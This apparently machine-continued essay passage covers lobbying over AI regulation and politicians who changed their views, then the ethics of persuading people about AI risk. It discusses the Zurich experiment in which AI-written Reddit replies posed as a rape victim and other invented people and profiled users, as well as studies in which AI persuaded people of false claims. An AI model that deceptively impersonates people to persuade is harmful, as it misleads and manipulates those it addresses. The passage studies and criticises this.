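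Most of these groups talk less about whether AI could cause a catastrophe than about who should regulate it and the harm delay would do. In 2025 they supported a plan in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* quotes the Consumer Technology Association, which called the moratorium essential to American leadership, and the Club for Growth, which said states "shouldn't regulate AI to death." American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* argues that contradictory state laws confuse developers and consumers.

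Some Democrats make a similar case. In *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, Congressman Liccardo (2026) opposes a moratorium on building data centers, arguing that no amount of regulation will stop AI development and that slowing it down would let China write the rules. A lawmaker who thinks China would carry on regardless could accept everything ControlAI says about the danger and still agree with him. More evidence that AI is dangerous would not address that lawmaker's objection, so it would be more useful to discuss whether an agreement with China could work.

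The AI industry has much better access to policymakers than its critics do. According to lgonza's assessment, British ministers met the industry about AI more than 530 times from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and met ControlAI about once. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered others by almost nine to one. But ControlAI concentrated on ordinary members of Parliament rather than ministers, and meeting companies is part of a minister's job.

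Access to policymakers doesn't guarantee success. R Street Institute's *In dramatic reversal, Senate kills AI-law moratorium* reports that the ten-year freeze had the backing of Republican leaders and technology trade groups, and echoed an idea the institute published in 2024. The idea reached a Senate bill, which fits the suggestion that outsiders have more influence while others are still drafting, but the Senate then removed it. These groups don't seem to publish how many people they briefed and how many changed their minds, so their work is even harder to evaluate than ControlAI's.

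### Politicians who changed their position

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who invested in telecommunications before entering politics, says in Semafor's *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a ‘hair on fire’* (2026) that he went from "interested" to "concerned," and eventually to "literally, hair on fire." He was worried about jobs and cyberattacks, not extinction. He said that business leaders were privately telling him about bigger job losses than they would admit in public, and that an Anthropic model called Mythos could break into almost any secure system.

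Warner's alarm didn't make him support every restriction. A month earlier he had called a proposed moratorium on new data centers "idiocy," and though he regretted the word, he still opposed the moratorium.

Abdul El-Sayed, then a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, did change his view of what to do about AI. In July 2026 his campaign proposed a federal agency to oversee it. Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026) reports that in September he said this plan didn't go far enough and called for a pause in development. As his reason, he cited Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just quit over fears that the technology could end humanity.

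Reuters reporter Rozen wrote that Coxon's resignation drew a broader response from Congress than earlier warnings by AI company employees had. It may have been persuasive for the same reason the legislative aide was, since Coxon gave up a job to give his warning, while a lobbyist is paid to give one. Another Anthropic scientist publicly agreed with him. Still, many of their colleagues stayed, and one resignation shows what one well-informed person believes rather than how likely a catastrophe is.

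Republican Senator Ted Cruz also seems to have changed his position, but he didn't explain why. GovTech reports that Cruz had long opposed bipartisan efforts to regulate the industry and once criticized such legislation as the product of far-fetched warnings. In September 2025, he proposed letting AI companies apply for temporary waivers from regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key GOP Senator Opens AI Regulation Debate Urging a Light Touch* (2025). A year later he was working with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune on a bill about "catastrophic risks." His post about the bill mentioned biological and nuclear threats, so he may be worried about people misusing AI without believing that AI itself could escape control.

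The Trump administration scrapped the previous administration's safety-testing rules, then in May 2026 began considering a government review of new models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos. Soon afterward, Trump abandoned his own executive order on AI. *Kelly Posts Piece on Trump Folding to Big Tech on AI*, from Sen. Mark Kelly's office, blames pressure from technology executives, but Kelly is a Democrat and a critic of the president.

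Politicians' explanations are weak evidence of what moved them. El-Sayed was weeks away from an election, and a dramatic resignation is a better reason to give voters than a poll or an adviser's memo. Voters may have been part of what moved these politicians anyway. Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* analyzed American discussion of AI over time and found that federal policymakers' attention tended to follow the public's, but only when the public discussed AI's economic effects. This fits Warner's emphasis on jobs, though the public discussing a topic first doesn't prove that it influenced policymakers.

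People also change their minds in the other direction. In The Fulcrum's *True Confessions of an AI Flip Flopper*, a commentator who used to put catastrophic risks first now worries more that society will miss out on AI's benefits. As with researchers, more people have probably changed their minds this way than have said so publicly.

Events and lobbying probably worked together that September. Work on the Senate bill began before Coxon's resignation, since Thune had said in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while." But *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the resignation had jolted some lawmakers into paying attention and that senators might introduce the bill within a week. AI companies and advocacy groups were already giving Senate staff their comments on the draft. Six days later, advocacy groups sent senators a letter, published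 by ARI (2026), that cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers. The groups asked for mandatory government safety standards, independent audits, and no weakening of state laws. People who already have a proposal and know the right staff can use an event like this before others have even secured a meeting.

Even so, the talks had stalled by the end of the month. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. After the election, members of both parties formed a caucus to work on AI safety legislation, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*. Joining a caucus is much easier for a politician than voting for a law that a large industry opposes, so membership is only weak evidence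 of how many would vote for such a law.

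## Which ways of persuading people about AI risk are ethical?

Giving someone accurate evidence and letting them judge it is ethical on almost any view, while inventing evidence is almost never ethical. Much persuasion about AI risk falls in between. A campaigner might tell a true story because it is hard to argue with, leave out a good counterargument, or talk about jobs while worrying about extinction. Whether these count as manipulation depends partly on what manipulation is, which philosophers disagree about.

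### What makes persuasion manipulative?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last substantively revised in March 2026) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups. On one view, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. Patients seem more willing to have an operation if the surgeon says 90% survive than if the surgeon says 10% die. A surgeon who chooses the first wording for that reason is influencing patients in a way few of them will notice. But nagging and guilt trips also seem manipulative, and they are easy to notice.

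Other philosophers think manipulation is a kind of trickery. Claudia Mills says that manipulators offer "bad reasons, disguised as good." Robert Noggle's version also covers feelings and attention, so it would include making someone feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong. Keith Dowding similarly proposes that persuaders in democratic debate shouldn't appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. The trickery view doesn't explain what is wrong with nagging either, since a teenager who nags for a phone may be honest about wanting one.

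The third view is that manipulation is pressure that falls short of force. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. This view covers nagging but not a lie told kindly. Some philosophers therefore say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure, but that doesn't explain what the two have in common.

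These accounts can lead to different judgments of the same conversation. Imagine that Nadia, who argued with Tom about the off switch, has a friend who quit an AI company because the work frightened him. She tells Tom about this friend truthfully, but she chose the story because she had read that people argue less with stories than with statistics.

Tom knows he is hearing a story and can think about it, so Nadia hasn't entirely bypassed his reasoning. But he may not know why she chose a story. Alan Strudler's version of the hidden-influence view suggests testing whether the method works only because the person doesn't know how it works. If Nadia could say, "I'm telling you this because it's harder to argue with," and the story would affect Tom just as much, she isn't relying on his ignorance.

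Whether Nadia is tricking Tom depends on what she uses the story to support. It is decent evidence that the work frightened someone who saw it up close, but weak evidence about the chance of catastrophe, especially if most of the friend's colleagues stayed. If Nadia knows this and lets Tom treat the story as strong evidence about that chance, she is tricking him.

The story puts no pressure on Tom unless he feels that he can't disagree without insulting her friend.

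Michael Klenk's account probably best explains why the case is uncomfortable. Klenk thinks people manipulate when they don't care whether their method shows the other person any good reasons. Nadia chose the story because she expected it to meet little resistance, and she never asked herself whether it was good evidence. She could easily fix this by adding, "He's only one person, and most of his team stayed."

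### Disclosing the aim to persuade

The best reason for persuaders to say what they are doing is that people listen differently to advice and to advocacy. Radim Belohrad argues that manipulators always present intentions that differ from their real ones. If Nadia invites Tom to lunch "to catch up" after spending all week planning how to change his mind, she has hidden something he would probably want to know.

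However, people try to persuade each other all the time without saying so, and their aim is usually obvious within a minute. Announcing it could also make a friend feel like a target. Still, persuaders can't easily claim that disclosing their aim would ruin their chances, since Costello and colleagues found that doing so didn't detectably reduce the effect of their AI dialogues.

A reasonable rule is that persuaders can stay silent about their aim when the other person already understands it, but not when silence would leave that person with a false belief. Someone who offers a lawmaker a neutral briefing on AI should say so if they work for a group that wants to ban superintelligence or a think tank that takes money from AI companies.

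### The Reddit experiment

An experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich shows that persuasion can be unethical even when the aim to persuade is obvious. It ran on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a "delta". Everyone there knows that the people replying want to persuade them.

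From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used AI models to write replies and posted them from accounts that appeared to belong to people. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their draft paper, describes three versions of the system. In the first, the AI saw only the post. In the second, it also saw the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI had guessed from up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments. The third used a model trained on replies that had won deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 possible replies, an AI judge picked the best, and the account usually waited at least several minutes before posting it. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content.

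The AI replied to 1,061 posts, of which the researchers analyzed the 478 that nobody had deleted.

| Who wrote the reply | Share that won a delta | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| AI with only the post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI with the writer's personal details | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI trained on successful replies | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

These figures may overstate how persuasive the AI was, because the researchers left out deleted posts, which made up more than half of the total. If the three versions got equal numbers of posts, about 70 of the 478 remaining writers awarded a delta. If nobody whose post was deleted did, the rate across all 1,061 would be about 7%, still more than twice the human rate. A delta is also a public thank-you, and nobody checked whether these people still held their new view a week later.

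The forum's moderators told users about the experiment in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* adds that the researchers, in their instructions to the AI that guessed people's details, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

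The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but said the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. Their argument is serious because people in paid experiments know they are being watched, and anyone who wants to manipulate a forum with AI can do so without an ethics committee's approval. According to The Decoder, the researchers stressed that their findings could help people defend themselves.

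Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen." Sara Gilbert of Cornell University thought it had harmed the forum, because members could no longer trust that they were talking to people. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that study participants have to know about the risks, even when the risks are low.

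The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, which involved no unwitting participants. But such a test can't show how people respond in a live discussion. A reader of Retraction Watch, drawing on the work of the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggested that the researchers could have asked members in advance whether they would accept secret experiments of this general kind. The reader expected most to say no, but thought that was no excuse for failing to ask.

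The university's ethics committee had given the researchers nonbinding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks minimal and declined to block publication. Reddit then announced formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. Swissinfo reported that an official was also concerned that the study might have violated data protection law, particularly by profiling users.

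The secrecy about AI is the hardest part to judge, because the study depended on it. Inventing lives for the AI was more clearly wrong. Readers are likely to give extra weight to a rape survivor's view of sexual violence, and no survivor existed. This was trickery, and the researchers could have avoided it by telling the AI to argue without claiming personal experience. The profiling also seems to have gained almost nothing, since the version with personal details did only about one point better than the version without them.

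### Mentioning the counterarguments

Honest people can also mislead by leaving things out. When AI Impacts listed counterarguments below its arguments for AI risk, three times as many people lowered their estimate of the risk as raised it. A worried advocate who knows this has a reason to leave out the counterarguments.

Nobody expects a defense lawyer to make the prosecution's case, and an advocate who leaves out counterarguments could likewise say that skeptics are free to present them. An advocate also can't mention every objection, and mentioning some can mislead people too. Someone who sees a list of objections with no replies may conclude that experts have refuted the argument, even if the objections are weak.

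But a trial has a lawyer on each side and a judge to enforce the rules, while Tom may hear only from Nadia. True statements can also mislead people. When Costello and colleagues told an AI to use only accurate claims, it still increased people's belief in conspiracy theories. An automated fact-check rated about 90% of the theories in their experiments as false.

Whether it is fair to leave out a counterargument depends on why mentioning it would make the message less persuasive. Leaving out a good objection is unfair because people who never hear it will end up more worried than the evidence justifies. If the objection only sounds good, the persuader can mention it and explain what is wrong with it. Either way, persuaders should at least bring up the objection that troubles them most, and they should give more of the other side when the listener is unlikely to hear it from anyone else.

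Another approach is to compare the effect of a conversation with the effect of a balanced discussion. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt propose this for AI models in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, using deliberative polls as the comparison. In these polls, randomly chosen citizens read balanced briefings, discuss policies in small groups, and question experts, giving their opinions before and after. It is a warning sign if talking to an AI moves people in the opposite direction from a deliberative poll on the same subject.

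Kroner Dale and colleagues had more than 4,000 Americans talk to one of six AI models about a topic from earlier polls, or about travel as a control. On average, opinions moved in the same direction as in the polls. But Democrats and Republicans had also moved closer together in the polls on US policy, and they did not after the AI conversations. The researchers acknowledge that an AI could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments, so passing the test doesn't prove that a conversation was fair.

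A rough version of this test is to imagine that a well-informed opponent is listening. If Nadia would have to change her story when a skeptical engineer joined the conversation, she should probably change it even when no engineer is there.

### Talking about jobs to prevent extinction

Some campaigners who worry about extinction want to start with other subjects. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs and children did better than messages about existential risk. Based on this, they propose that campaigners first engage people on harms closer to their own lives, then use that support to win rules broad enough to cover extinction as well. For instance, public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers.

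There is a good case for this strategy. Job losses and harm to children matter in themselves, and people often support the same law for different reasons. The paper's model is the environmental movement, which brought together people who cared about clean air, wildlife and energy security. A parent who asks for chatbots to be tested before release gets what they asked for, even if the campaigner was thinking about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues also published the strategy, so it isn't secret.

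Few of the parents who sign a petition will have read the paper, though. Dowding's rule would allow a campaigner to talk about children if the danger to children is one of the campaigner's own reasons, but not if the campaigner privately thinks chatbots are a minor problem and children are a useful way to get attention.

Parents and campaigners can also want different things. The paper warns that a campaign might stall at "shallow interventions," such as age restrictions on chatbots, but an age restriction may be exactly what a parent frightened about chatbots and suicide wants. If a campaign turned down that law to hold out for audits of the largest models, it would be using parents' fears for a purpose they hadn't agreed to. Campaigners could avoid this by naming both aims in the petition. Some people might then refuse to sign, but the campaign would otherwise have gained their support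 under false pretenses.

The paper's treatment of rare tragedies is harder to defend. The paper explains that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, so the death of one teenager can make such deaths seem more common than they are. It then recommends vivid stories of present harm to make AI a bigger political issue, "regardless of how common they may be." Trippenbach and colleagues don't tell anyone to claim that such deaths are common, but a campaigner who expects listeners to overestimate the danger and doesn't correct them is relying on their mistake. Campaigners could still tell the story and avoid much of this problem by saying how many cases are known, or that nobody knows.

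Opponents of regulation can also substitute one issue for another. A company might oppose a testing rule because of its cost but talk in public only about cancer patients waiting for new drugs. The patients' interests are real, and the company may care about them. But a lawmaker who knew the company was concerned about cost might look for a rule that spares medical research and keeps the testing, which would help the patients but not the company.

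### When fear is fair

Fear is the right response to some facts. If a doctor describes a dangerous tumor so cheerfully that the patient skips treatment, the doctor has misled the patient about how serious it is. Someone who believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone could argue that describing that risk in a flat voice is misleading too. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions graphic images of the dangers of smoking as an influence that isn't obviously manipulative, even when the images tell people nothing new.

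Fear depends much more on how vividly people can imagine something than on how likely it is. A detailed story about an AI releasing a virus might frighten people about as much whether the chance is 1% or 50%. On Noggle's account, trying to make someone feel an emotion that doesn't fit the situation is manipulative. But the two sides disagree about the situation itself, so an amount of fear that seems appropriate to Nadia will seem like panic to Tom.

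They don't have to settle that before judging how Nadia uses fear. She should tell Tom how likely she thinks the outcome is, so that he can judge how far to trust his reaction. She should also be willing to let his fear subside. If Tom hears that Hugging Face caught the escaped models and relaxes a little, he is responding to evidence. If Nadia then looks for a scarier story, she has started using fear itself to persuade him. Asking someone for a donation right after frightening them is also suspicious, because it gives them no time to think.

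In Johanna's experiment, the frightening article raised people's ratings of the risk more than the hopeful one did. That shows fear is effective, but not which group's ratings were closer to the truth. Those who read the hopeful article may have been too calm. People who doubt the risk can also misuse reassurance, by describing cures and prosperity in detail and dismissing the dangers in a sentence. They can appeal to fear too, such as the fear that China will win the AI race.

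### How sure should a persuader be?

Nadia and Tom could each be wrong about AI. On a strict view, neither should try to persuade anyone until they are very confident, because people make sacrifices for what they believe. A student might give up medical school to work on AI safety, or a government might delay a useful drug. Marcia Baron argues that wanting someone to do something and being reckless about how you get them to do it can be enough for manipulation, even without a plan to deceive.

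The opposing view is that warnings are most useful before anyone is certain. A passenger who smells smoke on a plane should tell the crew, even if it is probably burnt food. If everyone who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 10% kept quiet, the public would hear only from people with extreme estimates.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% can ethically say so, and can add that the estimate is mostly guesswork. It would be reckless to speak as if the figure were 90% or zero. It also makes sense to require more confidence for a large request, such as urging a friend to leave a career, than for a small one, such as recommending an article.

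A well-informed persuader can make a group's judgment worse by convincing too many of its members. If 21 friends each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question and decide independently, their majority will be right about 83% of the time. If someone who is right 70% of the time converts them all, each friend becomes more likely to be right, but the majority is right only 70% of the time because they all share that person's mistakes. Real friends read the same news and are never fully independent, so the loss would be smaller. This is still a reason to explain the evidence and let people reach different conclusions from it.

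People who expect extinction may think the stakes excuse some dishonesty. Most philosophers don't think manipulation is always wrong, all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. If manipulating him is acceptable to save a city, a few exaggerations might seem trivial when all of humanity is at risk.

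But unlike the interrogator, who knows there is a bomb, someone arguing about AI risk doesn't know there will be a catastrophe. A skeptic who believes that slowing AI down would lead to millions of deaths by delaying cures could use the same argument to excuse lying. If both sides reasoned this way, nobody could learn much from either. Even in the bomb case, it would be better to get the location without manipulation if possible, and people who argue about AI can usually use honest methods.

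### Do any methods favor the truth?

Since people on both sides may be wrong, it would help if they used methods that work better for true claims than for false ones. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander calls such methods asymmetric weapons in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (Slate Star Codex). Violence is symmetric, because it works equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong. Alexander thinks stories and emotional appeals are symmetric too. A health agency could make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company could respond with one about a man who got cancer from asbestos and survived thanks to research the company funded.

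Alexander's main example of an asymmetric method is a debate, held without an audience, between two people who both want to talk. They treat each other with respect, stick to an agreed subject, and accept that they may be wrong. Such debates are slow and reach few people, and Alexander expects them to change minds only a little at a time.

One way to measure how well a method meets the standard is

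truth advantage = average change when arguing for the true side − average change when arguing for the false side.

In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, nearly all the conspiracy theories were false, so arguing against them usually meant arguing for the truth. When standard GPT-4o was free to lie, it shifted people's beliefs by 12.9 points when arguing against the theories and 11.9 points when arguing for them, a difference of only about 1 point. When the researchers told it to use only accurate claims, the difference grew to 6.4 points (11.0 against and 4.6 for). The instruction cut the share of its checkable claims for the theories that were false from about 23% to 6%. The share of false claims against the theories hardly changed, going from 4.5% to 4.0%.

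So evidence gave true claims an advantage mainly when the speaker followed a rule against making things up. Listeners can't enforce that rule, and a speaker who breaks it may be just as persuasive.

More recent experiments are no more encouraging. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 tricky questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI, that argued for an assigned answer. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned whom to trust. 67% of the time, they followed an AI that had always been right, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. When they didn't see the correct answers, they followed the always-wrong AI 48% of the time and the always-right AI 38% of the time.

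Arguing for the true answer helped only when people were very confident in their own answer beforehand. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, and it has nothing to do with whether a claim is true.

Arguments about AI catastrophe resemble the version without feedback, because nobody can look up the answer. A persuader could be wrong for years and still be just as convincing. People can create some feedback by writing down predictions for the next year or two, as Nadia and Tom began to do when they named events that would change their estimates.

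| Method | Does it favor true claims? |
|---|---|
| Evidence from someone who makes nothing up | Somewhat, though selected facts can still mislead |
| Evidence from someone willing to lie | Not consistently |
| True personal stories | Probably not much, since both sides can usually find one |
| Fear, ridicule and flattery | Probably not |
| Private debate between two willing people | Plausibly, but nobody seems to have measured it |
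| Written predictions about the near future | Probably, but only on questions that events will settle |

A persuader who uses only the better methods may lose in the meantime to an opponent with a moving story. Alexander replies that if both sides use symmetric methods, the side that is right can win only by luck. The persuader could compromise by using a true story to get someone's attention and then giving the evidence that the story leaves out.

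Alexander later raised a more basic doubt, asking in an essay (recorded on Play Podcasts) whether rational debate on some subjects tends to lead people away from the truth. AI risk might be one of these subjects, although the two sides would disagree about which way debate misleads people. Skeptical forecasters think that long chains of clever reasoning make people expect disasters that never happen. Worried people could reply that demanding solid evidence makes people dismiss any danger that has no precedent.

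### Arguing that the risk is exaggerated

Skeptics sometimes say that the burden of proof is on people who predict something unprecedented. That can justify starting from a low estimate, and it's fair to say that nobody has shown that AI will cause extinction. But a skeptic who says that AI can't cause extinction is also making a forecast, and needs reasons for it.

Skeptics can also cite evidence selectively. Anyone who reassures people with the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk should mention that the same group badly underestimated AI progress. An advocate who cites that mistake should add that it is only weak evidence that their forecasts of catastrophe are wrong too.

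Skeptics are probably most tempted to use ridicule. Calling someone a doomer in front of colleagues makes it embarrassing for them to keep disagreeing, which is pressure in the sense that Faden, Beauchamp and King describe. It can silence them without changing their estimate of the risk. Worried people apply the same kind of pressure when they suggest that anyone who doubts the risk doesn't care about their children.

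Both sides also like to explain why their opponents believe what they do. A skeptic may say that worried people have joined something like a cult, and a worried person may say that skeptics can't face the thought of death. Some of these explanations could be true, but Tom could be afraid of death and still be right about the off switch. Such explanations can also be manipulative. One of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples of manipulation is making people doubt their own judgment so that they rely on yours.
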